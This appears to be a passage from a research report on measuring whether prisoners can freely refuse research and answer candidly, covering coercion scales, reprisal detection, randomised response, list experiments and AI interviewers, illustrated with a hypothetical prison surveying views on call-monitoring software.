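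In the third analysis, Christopher, Stein and colleagues tested 72 prisoners for therapeutic misconception, the mistake of confusing research with ordinary medical care. Researchers may assign treatments at random to find out whether they work, rather than choosing them to suit each patient as a doctor would. On average, each prisoner endorsed 70 per cent of the items that suggested this mistake, which does not mean that 70 per cent of the prisoners were confused. Scores were higher among Black and Latino participants than white ones, among older and less educated people, and in trials related to substance abuse. They were also higher among prisoners who believed that the trial was the only way to get treatment they needed.

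A prisoner who makes this mistake can honestly say he felt free, but he agreed to something other than what the researchers were offering. The same could happen if a prison presented call monitoring mainly as suicide prevention and prisoners endorsed it without realizing that investigators would also use the calls.

### The Coercion Assessment Scale

If a prisoner says only that he felt "somewhat coerced", a researcher does not know what to fix. The Coercion Assessment Scale, written for people with drug problems who are in the criminal justice system, asks about each source of pressure separately. Dugosh, Festinger and colleagues (2014) held focus groups to find pressures that an earlier version had missed, then tested the longer version during a real trial (*Developing an index to measure the voluntariness of consent to research*).

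It has 13 statements, which Festinger (2017), in *Empirical Assessment of Informed Consent, Voluntariness, and Social Harms in Research*, lists in full:

| Source of pressure | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| General | Someone talked me into it; it was entirely my choice; I joined though I did not want to; I could not say no |
| Court and supervision | The judge would like it; my probation officer would like it; it would help my criminal case; it would please my attorney |
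| Treatment staff | Refusing would look bad to my case manager; refusing would look bad to my counselor |
| Money | I could not say no because of the money |
| Other people | Refusing would cause problems with my family; refusing would cause problems with others in the programme |

People rate each statement from 1, "not at all", to 4, "a lot". If a researcher reverses the rating for the statement about free choice and adds up all the ratings, the total runs from 13 to 52.

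A total score can hide the pressure that affected a person's decision. Someone who gives the judge's wishes a 4 and feels no other pressure scores 16. Someone who feels "a little" pressure from six sources scores 19, even if none of them affected his decision. A deployer should read each answer separately and ask further questions if even one is a 4.

The family and peer items belong there because pressure also comes from sources other than authority. Marlowe, Kirby and colleagues (1996) found in *Assessment of coercive and noncoercive pressures to enter drug abuse treatment* that clients in outpatient cocaine treatment felt much less influence from the law than from informal social and psychological pressures.

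The scale gives consistent results. When people answered it again three to five days later, an average of 87 per cent of their answers were the same. Those who reported any pressure on a more general questionnaire, the Iowa Coercion Questionnaire, also scored higher on this one. But a guarded person may give the same guarded answers both times and on both questionnaires. Neither comparison checks the answers against what a judge or counselor would have done.

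People who believed that outside forces control their lives also endorsed more items. *Examining Attitudes about and Influences on Research Participation among Forensic Psychiatric Inpatients* (Magyar, Edens and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar link among 148 patients, who on the whole expected little pressure to join hypothetical studies. People in a locked institution are often right to believe that others control their lives, so the link doesn't necessarily show that the scale partly measures temperament.

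### What an independent intermediary changed

Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues also tried to reduce the pressure people felt, in *Do research intermediaries reduce perceived coercion to enter research trials* (2011). They recruited 84 clients of a drug court, where a judge supervises people's addiction treatment, into a study already under way. They randomly assigned each client to the usual consent process or to one with an intermediary. The intermediaries were doctoral students in psychology who did not work for the research team, the treatment programme or the court. They sat in on the consent process, talked to each client alone before the client signed anything, and left their contact details.

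Clients who met an intermediary were less inclined to think that taking part would affect how clinical and judicial staff saw them. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they name no other perception that improved. An intermediary would probably not relieve some other pressures, since a client who joins for the money still needs it after meeting one.

The conversation also did not change the judge's powers. An intermediary who reassures clients corrects a mistake if staff ignore who takes part, but makes clients less safe if staff keep a list of people who refuse. The managers of the invented prison would have to destroy any such list before sending someone to reassure prisoners.

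Paying people more does not seem to make them feel more coerced. In two experiments that Festinger describes, researchers randomly assigned addiction-treatment clients to receive between $10 and $160 for a follow-up visit, in cash or gift cards. Neither felt coercion nor new drug use differed significantly between the payments. Most of the 50 HIV-positive prisoners surveyed for *Financial Payments for Participating in Research While Incarcerated* denied that payment would unduly influence them, although those who had less education or had spent longer in prison felt more susceptible.

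These results are better evidence about coercion than about undue influence. Someone who ignores a risk because of a large reward usually feels lucky rather than pressured, so a researcher would have to test whether they still understand the risk.

### Surveys of other prisoners and the tuberculosis vaccine study

Low reports of pressure are not limited to people who joined clinical trials. In *Voluntary Consent in Correctional Settings*, Edens, Epstein and colleagues (2011) asked more than 600 people in prisons and community corrections in Texas and Florida about an imaginary research project. On average, participants expected little coercive influence on their decisions. The questions covered several possible pressures, including inducements from staff and threats from other prisoners, but because the project was imaginary, nobody had to face the consequences of refusing.

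*Incarcerated Women's Experiences and Perceptions of Participating in Research* (Schelbe, Hardwick and colleagues, 2018) analysed what 227 women in two prisons wrote or said about taking part in a study of victimization. The women were overwhelmingly positive, and the vast majority would take part again. They valued the chance to tell their stories, reflect and help others, though some said the questions brought back painful memories. These responses are good evidence that the study treated the women well, but weaker evidence that they could have declined, because a person can be glad afterwards about something she had felt obliged to do.

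Pires, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew out more disagreement by asking prisoners in Brazil on what terms they would join research. For *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research*, they held seven focus groups with 64 men and 27 women in seven prisons. These prisoners had much to gain from a vaccine, since the risk of tuberculosis in South American prisons is 26 times that of the general population, and 60 per cent of them had shared a cell with someone who had the disease.

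Many said they would join a vaccine trial if researchers explained the risks and took responsibility for any harm. Others refused outright. One man would not take a vaccine that researchers were testing only on prisoners. "I would only accept it if it were for everyone," he said. He was objecting to unfairness, which was also the commission's concern in 1976. The Coercion Assessment Scale would not have recorded his objection, because he could feel free to refuse and still think the trial unjust.

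In another study, *Developing an ethical framework for the recruitment of people who inject drugs*, three prisoners among the 21 people interviewed made a related complaint. They saw their low pay, and the prison's access to their information without their input, as signs of an exploitative system. A questionnaire that asks only about threats would miss this complaint, which a deployer of monitoring software would want to know about.

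The Brazilian prisoners also distinguished between the people asking. One praised the researchers for letting everyone choose whether to stay. Another said that Covid vaccination had been compulsory in practice, because "we've already been threatened with losing visits". They generally trusted outside researchers more than prison staff, so telling the university team that they felt free to refuse would not show that they felt equally free with the prison's own doctors.

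Even so, prison staff had chosen the potential participants, and only two of the 93 people approached went back to their cells. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that prisoners in a group might have kept quiet about gangs or pressure from the authorities, and they suggest adding private interviews or anonymous surveys.

### Why few reports of pressure do not show that people could refuse

Almost all of this research leaves out the people who refused, even though they would be the ones to know if a prison had punished refusal. In The Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically*, Charles Lidz, who worked with Christopher on both the survey and the interviews, calls the interview sample biased because it has so few refusers. About 15 of his group's 800 to 900 interviews were with people who had turned down a study.

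People's reports of pressure also do not always match whether they had a choice. In *Perceived coercion to enter treatment among involuntarily and voluntarily admitted patients*, only two thirds of the patients legally forced into addiction treatment agreed that they felt pressured to enter because of a legal requirement, as did 12 per cent of those who had entered voluntarily. A researcher who used that question to identify people unable to refuse would miss a third of them and wrongly include some who had a choice. Some of the forced patients may have wanted treatment anyway, in which case they answered honestly, but the question did not measure whether they could refuse.

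Low expectations have a similar effect. A clinical trial can look generous to someone who expects almost nothing from the prison doctor. People who never had a choice may not think to complain about its absence, and questionnaire designers may then remove the questions about it. *Perceived coercion amongst healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a scale whose designers dropped two statements, one about having chosen to treat Covid patients and one about having been willing to, because most of the workers had never had a choice. Dropping them may have made the scale tidier, but an employer who used it would learn how staff felt about treating these patients without recording that they had been ordered to do it.

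People may also be afraid of whoever is asking. In *Coercion and informed consent in research involving prisoners*, Moser, Arndt and colleagues (2004) studied 30 mentally ill prisoners, some of whom took part to appear cooperative in the hope of better treatment. The researchers concluded that the prison may have influenced the prisoners' decisions without coercing them. But prisoners who join a study to appear cooperative have the same motive to say they joined freely.

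How much an absence of complaints shows depends on how likely frightened people are to speak up. Suppose 70 people in the invented prison join a study, 20 of them only because they are afraid to refuse. If each of the 20 independently has a two-thirds chance of admitting this in a survey, the chance that all stay silent is (1/3)^20, or about one in 3.5 billion. If nobody complained, that would be excellent evidence that the prison was not frightening people into the study. But if each has only a 1 in 20 chance of admitting it, the chance that all stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. A survey with no complaints would look the same in both cases, so it cannot show which chance of admitting fear is correct.

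### The case for believing prisoners

Lidz objects to treating prisoners as a special kind of person. He says that they, like everyone, have varied and sometimes odd reasons for their decisions, and that he signed his own mortgage without fully understanding it. He thinks the test is whether researchers treat each prisoner as a full human being. Moser and colleagues suggest that ethicists consider whether prisoners have become an overprotected population. Many of the Brazilian prisoners insisted that decisions about research were theirs to make.

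If a researcher takes "I felt forced" as evidence of coercion and "I felt free" as evidence of fear, no answer could change her mind. She would also have trouble explaining why she believes prisoners when they criticize the prison. Christopher's interviewees told strangers about hostile officers and nurses, which suggests that fear had not silenced them completely.

This is a good reason to accept prisoners' accounts of what they felt, but it doesn't show that they knew how staff would have responded to a refusal, since most of them never refused. A researcher who believes all 55 interviews may still need to follow some people who say no and see what happens to them. That would be more respectful and informative than guessing at hidden fears.

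### A short protocol

The managers of the invented prison could test their survey invitation on 40 prisoners drawn at random from the full roll before surveying anyone about call monitoring. This would measure pressure to answer the survey, not pressure to accept the monitoring.

Someone with no ties to the prison or the vendor should issue the invitation and take consent. *Determining the Prevalence and Incidence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Prisons in England* describes a study that gave this job to an independent tester and trained other prisoners to answer questions about it. *An exploration of reported food intake among inmates who gained body weight* reports that the vast majority of Canadian prisoners refused when summoned by loudspeaker, but roughly half of those eligible came forward when asked to volunteer. Giving their names to a staff member increased these prisoners' confidence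 in the study, so the managers should ask prisoners whom they trust before assuming it will be an outsider.

Refusing has to be safe and hard for officers to notice. In *The feasibility of following up prisoners, with mental health problems, after release*, researchers told prisoners that they could return to their cells and that staff would hear they had done everything asked of them. The invented prison could also let people who decline sit with the interviewer for as long as an interview usually takes.

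The interviewer should ask about pressure after explaining the survey but before starting it, while there is still time to fix a problem. Useful questions include:

- What do you think will happen if you say no?
- Has anyone encouraged you to take part, or told you not to?
- Would refusing look bad to an officer, or affect your parole?
- Who will see your answers, and what will they use them for?
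- Is there anything unfair about asking prisoners this?

The interviewer should repeat the questions afterwards, and again with people who have since left the prison and no longer depend on it. Former prisoners on parole may still be cautious.

The managers should agree in advance on the results that would stop the survey:

| Result among the 40 | Response |
|---|---|
| Anyone reports a threat or a punishment for refusing | Stop, protect that person, and have an outside body investigate |
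| Four or more say they could not refuse | Stop and remove the cause before trying again with new people |
| Nobody declines | Pause and find out why |
| More than a quarter misunderstand who will see the answers or expect help with parole | Rewrite the explanation and test it again |

The limit of four is 10 per cent, the share of false answers that was enough to tie the earlier vote of 60 to 40 against monitoring. If the survey result is more lopsided, more false answers would be needed to tie it, but the managers do not know beforehand how lopsided it will be. The limit of a quarter is a judgement call. Understanding can improve quickly. In one experiment that Festinger reports, people who could earn $5 for each correct answer scored 65 per cent on a quiz about their study, while those who could not scored 42 per cent.

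It is suspicious that nobody refused, because almost any survey gets some refusals. If a fifth of people outside prison would decline this one, the chance that 40 people equally free to refuse would all accept is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. Boredom might explain why everyone accepted, since the prisoners in Moser's study gave it as a reason for taking part. The interviewer could test this by offering the next group something else to do for the hour.

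## Getting candid answers from people who fear reprisal

A prisoner who can safely decline a survey may still lie when he answers it. He may expect an officer to read his form, or worry that his cellmate will see which box he ticks. Researchers can keep his answer away from the people he fears, or design the question so that his answer reveals little about him even if someone reads it. Prison inspectors have long experience keeping answers private, and much of their practice would suit a survey about AI.

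### Who asks, and whom they ask

HMI Prisons, the inspectorate for prisons in England and Wales, surveys prisoners at the start of every inspection. On 11 May 2026 it surveyed Risley, an English prison with 1,013 prisoners, almost the same number as the invented prison. *Prisoner survey methodology, results and analyses* (2026) reports that the inspectorate's own researchers drew a random sample from Risley's population list that day. They handed out 220 questionnaires in person and collected 202 completed ones, a response rate of 92 per cent.

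The inspectors wanted a margin of error of 7 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. In a very large population this takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.07² = 196 answers. In a population of 1,013 it takes about 165. The inspectors assumed that 75 per cent of people would respond, so they had to approach 220.

Drawing the names on the day gives managers little time to coach anyone. Prison staff neither choose the participants nor know who they are, according to Russell Webster, who writes a blog on drugs and crime. An officer might still notice who receives an envelope, so researchers could also give similar envelopes, containing a puzzle or a leaflet, to prisoners outside the sample.

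The inspectorate has a reputation that a new survey team would lack. In the *HMIP prisoner survey user guide* (2023), Nick Hardwick, a former chief inspector, attributes the exceptional response rate to prisoners' trust in the inspectorate and their wish to improve prison for themselves and others. The managers of the invented prison could copy every step of the procedure and still get far fewer replies, particularly if prisoners thought the software company was paying for the survey.

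In *Quid Pro Quo in Prison Research*, Jason Warr, a criminologist who took part in research while he was a prisoner, explains why an outsider can get honest answers. He writes that other people in prison report, record and judge everything a prisoner says about himself, and any of it may have consequences. Talking to a researcher who had promised confidentiality let him be honest without that risk. He also valued the human contact, and admits that some prisoners just want to get out of their cells. But his account, like most evidence of this kind, comes from someone who agreed to talk.

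Studies in prisons are often not fully independent of the prison. *Determining the Prevalence and Incidence of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Prisons in England* describes a study in 28 prisons where an officer escorted each independent tester and opened the cell door. The prisons also chose the peer mentors who answered other prisoners' questions, and officers could exclude anyone they considered a security risk. This probably did little harm in a study that enrolled 6,496 prisoners for nose and throat swabs, but it would matter more in a survey about software that officers use. The survey team in the invented prison should ask each wing to elect its own mentors, and officers should stay out of earshot.

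A procedure that makes people comfortable can also bias the sample. The Canadian researchers stopped summoning prisoners by loudspeaker because the prisoners disliked being called without knowing why. They then interviewed 754 volunteers but kept no record of who had declined, according to *An exploration of reported food intake among inmates who gained body weight*. Volunteers may differ from everyone else, as the men in Jackson's research pool did. The invented prison could avoid both problems by keeping the random sample and having the survey team deliver each invitation by hand, with an explanation.

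### Where they answer, and who keeps the answers

Prison inspectors give each participant a questionnaire, available in 14 languages, and a sealable envelope, and say when they will return to collect it. According to HMI Prisons, researchers interview people who have difficulty reading or writing, so those prisoners have to tell another person their answers. Prisoners who fill in the form themselves may not be alone either, since 28 per cent of respondents at Risley shared a cell or dormitory. Someone in a shared cell should be able to fill in the form elsewhere.

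For longer conversations, researchers need a private room. Seaward, Wangmo and colleagues (2021), in *What characterizes a good mental health professional in court-mandated treatment settings?*, interviewed 41 older prisoners and patients in Switzerland in separate rooms where nobody could overhear them. Privacy mattered because the courts had ordered their treatment, and a therapist may have to pass on what a patient says to the authorities who decide on his release. But contacts in the prison administration or the mental health service had first approached the participants, so staff could know who had agreed to talk, even if they never learned what was said.

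The consent form can be a risk, because it may be the only document with the participant's name on it. Many prisoners hesitated to sign anything because they read poorly or feared reprisals, so the Canadian team accepted spoken consent.

For *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (2026), Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues interviewed former prisoners and relatives of prisoners in Washington State about prison technology. They transcribed the recordings themselves instead of sending them to an outside service. They kept the names they needed for payments in a separate file and did not ask about anyone's crimes or sentence. Two weeks before submitting the paper, they sent it to the participants, who could ask them to remove anything that seemed sensitive or misleading.

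Survey answers can identify someone even without a name. At Risley, six respondents were on R wing and only one was in the segregation unit, so a table of answers by wing would have shown what that man thought of the staff. The inspectorate compares groups within a prison only if each has at least 10 respondents and makes up at least a tenth of the total. It also does not publish prisoners' written comments, which may describe incidents that staff would recognize.

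The invented prison needs a way to remind prisoners who have not replied without linking anyone to his answers. Each prisoner could put his form in an unmarked envelope, then put that envelope inside a numbered one. An outside body would tick off the number, separate the two envelopes, and only then open the inner one. Managers and the vendor would see totals for groups of at least 10 people, but not the forms.

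Researchers should not promise more secrecy than they can provide. In the Covid study, the prison isolated anyone who tested positive, so other people on the wing could identify them, and the information sheet warned participants about this. The survey team should likewise say beforehand whether it will report a threat of suicide or violence, and to whom.

### How to detect reprisals

Punishment for talking to an outsider may look like ordinary prison administration. HMI Prisons (2024), a protocol with the prisons ombudsman and two groups of lay monitors, lists loss of a job, a move to another cell or prison, and a change of security category among the possible sanctions, along with threats, isolation and the loss of food or visits. The treaty behind the protocol protects people who give inspectors any information, "whether true or false". If it protected only true statements, an official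 could punish a prisoner for criticizing the prison and claim he had lied.

Under the protocol, whoever receives an allegation first talks to the prisoner and tries to proceed with his consent. That person then refers it to a suitable senior manager, or to someone more senior if the allegation is very serious or the manager's response is poor, and sets a deadline for a reply. The inspectorate logs every allegation. Lay monitors, who can talk to the prisoner out of staff's sight and hearing, watch how the prison treats him for as long as he may be at risk. This matters because the prisoner remains with the staff he has criticized after the inspector leaves.

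The protocol describes known sanctions as rare, but the UN's *Policy of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2016) describes reprisals as a frequent problem. The subcommittee works in many countries, which may explain the difference, but some English cases may also go unreported. At Risley, 30 per cent of respondents said they would not report bullying by staff, and another 15 per cent did not know whether they would. Of the 106 who had wanted to make a complaint, 25 said someone had prevented them.

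On its visits, the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture appoints one member to handle reprisals, hands out an information sheet, and may return to places it has already visited. In a country report, it also advised a national monitoring body to give interviewees a leaflet explaining how to report reprisals. Such a leaflet is useful only if prisoners can contact the monitors without going through an officer.

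In the invented prison, the outside body could also look for reprisals that nobody reports. Suppose it invites 500 of the 1,000 prisoners to take the survey, chosen at random. If there were no reprisals, the invited and uninvited prisoners should afterwards lose jobs, face searches and move cells at about the same rate, because only chance decided who was invited. If 40 of those invited lost their jobs within six months, compared with 20 of the others, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times. The outside body should request the records of all 1,000 prisoners, so that the request doesn't reveal whom it invited.

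This comparison would miss reprisals against two or three people. If an officer punished one person for an angry comment, the totals would barely change, so the monitors would still have to visit people and ask about reprisals.

### Randomised response

Some prisoners will not believe any promise of confidentiality. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects them by letting chance decide some of their answers. In a common version, each prisoner rolls a die where nobody else can see it. If he rolls a one he must say "yes", and if he rolls a six he must say "no". On any other roll, he truthfully answers the question "Do you object to software monitoring your calls?" Nobody who reads a "yes" can tell whether the prisoner was answering the question or had rolled a one.

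Researchers cannot learn what an individual thinks, but they can work out the share of objectors in the group. Call this share π. One sixth of people say "yes" because of the die, and two thirds answer truthfully, so

P(yes) = 1/6 + (2/3)π

and therefore

π = (P(yes) − 1/6) / (2/3)

Suppose 300 prisoners in the invented prison answer. When the survey team asks them directly, 90 (30 per cent) say they object. When they use the die, 170 say "yes". The estimated share who object is then (170/300 − 1/6) / (2/3) = 60 per cent, twice the share who objected openly.

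The randomness added by the die makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points, which is the square root of P(yes)(1 − P(yes))/300, divided by 2/3. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 52 to 68 per cent. If everyone had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 2.8 points. To match that precision with the die, the team would need about 2.3 times as many people.

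The protection is weaker than it may seem. On average, 50 of the 300 prisoners roll a one, 50 roll a six, and 200 answer truthfully. If 180 of the 300 object, the 170 who say "yes" include about 150 objectors and 20 people who don't object. A manager who took every "yes" as an objection would be right 88 per cent of the time. He could not prove that any one man objected, but a suspicious officer may act without proof.

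The team could protect people better by forcing "yes" on two faces of the die and "no" on two others. The manager's guess would then be right 75 per cent of the time, but the standard error would double to 8.6 points. Collecting the answers without names and using the die as extra protection would still be safer.

The method also depends on people following instructions that may seem odd or dangerous. A prisoner who does not object but rolls a one has to say he does, even though that may get him into trouble. The table shows the average result if 180 of the 300 prisoners really object.

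| What the 300 prisoners do | "Yes" answers | Estimated share of objectors |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the instructions | 170 | 60% |
| Half of the objectors who should answer truthfully say "no" | 110 | 30% |
| Everyone who rolls a one says "no" | 120 | 35% |
| Everyone ignores the die and picks an answer at random | 150 | 50% |
| Everyone says "no" | 0 | −25% |

The managers would know something had gone wrong if the estimate were negative, but an estimate of 30 or 35 per cent looks plausible, and they could not tell from the total alone that it was too low.

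Randomised response has worked well in some experiments and badly in others. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a referendum on an anti-abortion measure, then compared their answers with the official result. Direct questions considerably understated the vote against the measure, while randomised response was among the methods that came closest to the real figure. But in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found that randomised response sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions, and even negative ones. Participants worried that others would take an innocent "yes" as an admission.

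Prisoners have more reason for that worry than most people. The survey team should therefore practise with a harmless question first, such as whether someone likes the prison's tea, and let prisoners explain the method to each other. The team should also include a question for which the true percentage is already known. If 40 per cent of prisoners share cells and the die method gives an estimate of 15 per cent, people are not following the instructions.

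Assigning each prisoner at random to the direct question or the die would be better still, since someone who has already denied objecting may feel he has to repeat the denial. A higher estimate with the die would suggest that fear had kept some of those asked directly from admitting that they object. Careless answers alone could not easily explain a rise from 30 to 60 per cent, because random answers pull the estimate towards 50.

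### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer inside a count. The survey team randomly divides 300 prisoners into two groups of 150. The first group reads four ordinary statements, such as "Calls cost too much" and "My wing needs more phones". The second reads the same four, plus "I object to software monitoring my calls". Each prisoner writes down how many statements he agrees with, but not which ones.

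Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should agree with the same number of the four ordinary statements on average. The second group also sees a fifth statement, that they object to monitoring. If the first group agrees with an average of 2.1 statements and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent object to monitoring.

Prisoners may find this easier than rolling a die, and nobody has to say something untrue. But the estimate is much less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1/150 + 1/150, or 11.5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 37 to 83 per cent. To match the precision of the die method, the team would need more than 2,100 prisoners, over twice as many as the prison holds.

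Some counts also reveal a person's answer. A prisoner in the second group who writes "5" has agreed with the statement about monitoring, so an objector who agrees with everything else may write "4" to be safe. The team can make this rare by including ordinary statements that few people would endorse together, such as "I would rather write letters than phone" and "I would like longer calls". It should not fill the list with statements that nobody agrees with, because a count of 1 in the second group would then reveal almost as much as a direct answer.

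Researchers may use list experiments more often than they need to. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined 30 years of list experiments and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly usually distorted answers to direct questions by less than 10 percentage points, and on some topics hardly at all. If the distortion in the invented prison were only 5 points, a direct question would normally give an estimate closer to the truth than a list experiment with 300 people. If it were 30 points, the list experiment would do better despite its wide interval.

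Most of those experiments involved people who did not live under the control of the organization questioning them, so the typical result is a poor guide to prisons. That result is still a reason to test whether fear is distorting the answers before using a complicated method to correct for it. For a prison of 1,000 people, randomised response is usually the better of the two indirect methods if prisoners understand it.

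### People who do not answer

Neither method reveals anything about people who throw the questionnaire away. Suppose the 300 prisoners who answered were among 500 whom the survey team invited, and 60 per cent of them, or 180, object to monitoring. The other 200 could all support it, or they could all object. The true share of objectors among the 500 therefore lies between

180/500 = 36 per cent and (180 + 200)/500 = 76 per cent

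The gap between these bounds is 40 percentage points, the share of people who did not answer. The gap would be the same if 5,000 people had received invitations and 3,000 had answered. Allowing for the uncertainty from the die widens the range to roughly 31 to 81 per cent.

So the managers can't yet say that most prisoners object, although it is likely. Objectors would be a minority only if fewer than 70 of the 200 who did not answer objected. That is less than 35 per cent, compared with 60 per cent of those who did answer. The managers would need a reason to think the two groups differ so much. One possible reason is that supporters of monitoring stayed silent for fear that other prisoners would call them informers, while those angry about it were keen to reply.

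Researchers often adjust for non-response by giving more weight to answers from groups that replied less. If few young prisoners answer, each young respondent counts for more. This helps when the young prisoners who answered think like those who did not, but it fails when people stay silent out of fear, because frightened people of any age then differ from the respondents used to represent them.

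Raising the response rate is a more reliable solution. If 92 per cent of the 500 had answered, as at Risley, and 60 per cent of them had objected, the share of all 500 who objected would be between about 55 and 63 per cent. The managers could then say that most of those invited objected, whatever the nonrespondents thought, though the die would still add some uncertainty.

When the response rate is low, the survey team can learn more by visiting a few dozen of the people who did not reply than by collecting hundreds of extra forms. Suppose it picks 50 of the 200 at random and sends someone the prisoners trust to visit each of them. If 40 answer and 24 of those object, then between 24 and 34 of the 50 object, depending on the views of the 10 who did not answer. Applying those shares to all 200 narrows the estimated share of objectors among the whole 500 from 36–76 per cent to about 55–63 per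 cent, before allowing for chance.

The visitor must still accept a refusal. A prisoner who has ignored two letters may have decided not to take part, and a third approach could feel like an order.

### Asking people who have left prison

People who have left prison have less to fear from its staff. Eiger and colleagues decided not to interview current prisoners because they could answer their research questions without exposing prisoners to extra risk. They interviewed 12 people who had been in prison and five relatives of current or former prisoners. They recruited participants through advocacy organizations and then through the participants' contacts, and paid them $35 an hour.

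The participants described constant monitoring and apparently arbitrary censorship of their messages. One said of phone calls, email and music in prison, "You give consent by being there." Without being asked, everyone also brought up how much the services cost and how badly they worked. One man recalled paying 50 cents to send a message when prison jobs paid about 20 cents an hour. A survey with only a single question for or against monitoring would not have recorded these complaints.

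The sample cannot show how common such views are. It came from one region, many participants knew each other, and people in touch with an advocacy group may be more critical than others. The researchers also did not study surveillance cameras, because they were interested in devices prisoners use themselves.

A postal survey gives people more privacy and time than an interview. For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026), Savage, Nava and colleagues mailed ten open questions to men who had been in California prisons and had gone through parole hearings. The 31 who took part had several weeks to reply and could skip any question. One of the researchers had spent over 25 years in prison. The team covered the postage but, to avoid undue influence, did not pay the men for their time, which was about 35 minutes each.

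The men wanted help dealing with biased parole boards rather than tools to expose them. They suggested apps to keep certificates together, explain what commissioners mean by terms such as "insight", and help Spanish-speaking relatives prepare documents. These suggestions seem milder than the criticism in Washington State, but Eiger and colleagues asked about threats to privacy, while Savage and colleagues asked what would help people prepare for parole. A man who wants an app for his certificates could still object to the prison listening to his calls.

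The parole study also helps explain why prisoners may be guarded in surveys. Before their hearings, the men had read transcripts, rehearsed answers and compiled profiles of individual commissioners. Some said that boards treated educated, articulate prisoners as manipulative. Someone who has spent years learning what officials want to hear may answer a survey the same way, especially if it comes from the prison.

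Researchers sometimes consult people who work with prisoners rather than prisoners themselves. *AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to evaluate language models, designed with nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who help people repair harm without relying on punishment. The practitioners first discussed their values in interviews, and six joined a group session to imagine useful technology. The researchers then planned to have people choose between pairs of AI answers, rate how well each answer reflected those values, and mark the words that influenced the rating. This would record reasons that an ordinary preference label leaves out. But the nine were experts with views of their own, so a deployer could not count their ratings as prisoners' preferences.

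Former prisoners may still have reasons to be cautious. Those on parole can be sent back to prison, and they may have friends or relatives inside. One participant in the Washington study was afraid to use social media after leaving prison, wondering, "what if I'm not allowed on here?" Former prisoners' knowledge also goes out of date. Several participants had known one company's tablets before another company's replaced them, and none could report on software that a prison introduced last month. Former prisoners are the easiest group for researchers to ask, but that group leaves out people serving life sentences who are never released.

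Current prisoners know how the system works today, and former prisoners can usually speak more freely about it. The invented prison's survey team should ask both, and use the die to check whether former prisoners are less afraid. If the die raises the share of objectors from 30 to 60 per cent inside the prison but makes no clear difference among former prisoners, fear probably explains much of the increase. If the share rises equally in both groups, release has not made people feel safe. If former prisoners object less than current prisoners even with the die, they may have come to think differently, or have lived under a different system.

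### AI interviewers on a prison's own devices

An AI interviewer could ask follow-up questions in many languages, read them aloud to people who cannot read, and talk to every prisoner on the same day. It could also spare people the embarrassment of telling a stranger about an illness or an assault. There is some evidence that people find it easier to confide in a computer. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves than those who believed a person was.

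*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a newer experiment with 70,000 job applicants, some interviewed by human recruiters and others by an AI voice agent. The AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, and 78 per cent of the applicants who could choose picked the AI. This result is more useful here than one from anonymous volunteers because the applicants depended on the employer for a job. But they were trying to impress the employer, not criticize it, and they knew it would use the interview to judge them. A prisoner needs to know that the prison will not use the interview that way.

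Both results are about the interviewer, while a prisoner's main worry may be the recording. People in the 2014 study relaxed when they thought nobody was controlling the interviewer, but a prisoner who talks to the prison's machine has good reason to think that somebody will read the transcript later. Participants in the Washington study reported that staff could read every message on prison tablets, and that some messages arrived late or not at all without explanation. Prisoners would see an AI survey on the same tablet as another monitored service.

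Companies already offer machines of this kind. UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026) describes AIDA, a booth where prisoners talk to an AI chatbot instead of a caseworker. Yael Eiger, who led the Washington study, saw it at a trade show for prison and police officials. A booth keeps cellmates and passing officers from overhearing, but it doesn't stop the prison from opening a recording. A prisoner who needs the chatbot's help with his case also has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever reads the conversation.

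A spoken interview could also identify a prisoner who never gave his name. Companies already sell software that matches voices across prison calls, so if the booth stored his voice, the prison could compare it with a recorded call. Randomised response would not protect him if the tablet rolled the die, because the tablet could store the number. He would have to roll a physical die out of view of the camera.

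Savage and colleagues recommend building parole tools for relatives and volunteers outside prison, partly because prisons must approve anything that prisoners use and might turn it against them. An AI interviewer for current prisoners can't avoid the prison's involvement as easily, but an outside body could bring in its own devices that need no network connection or login, and take them away afterwards. Prisoners would type their answers or press buttons, and the body would delete any recordings of those who had to speak.

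Even then, the AI interviewer should have to do better than paper. At Risley, a survey returned in sealed envelopes had a 92 per cent response rate, and 41 respondents reported that staff had bullied or victimized them. The survey team in the invented prison could randomly assign 150 people to the envelope and 150 to the AI interviewer, and ask both groups the same question about monitoring. If 60 per cent objected to monitoring on paper and only 45 per cent did so with the AI, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the team should go back to paper. If the AI interviewer produced as many objections as paper, it would be worth keeping for prisoners who cannot read, who would otherwise have to give their answers to a person.

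## Reading answers shaped by confinement or dependence

A prisoner may sincerely tick "I accept the monitoring" on a confidential form, but he may also have stopped expecting private phone calls years ago. His acceptance is then an adaptive preference, one he formed or lowered because he had few options. If the managers of the hypothetical prison read it as approval, they mistake an effect of imprisonment for a favorable view of the software.

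### The fox and the grapes

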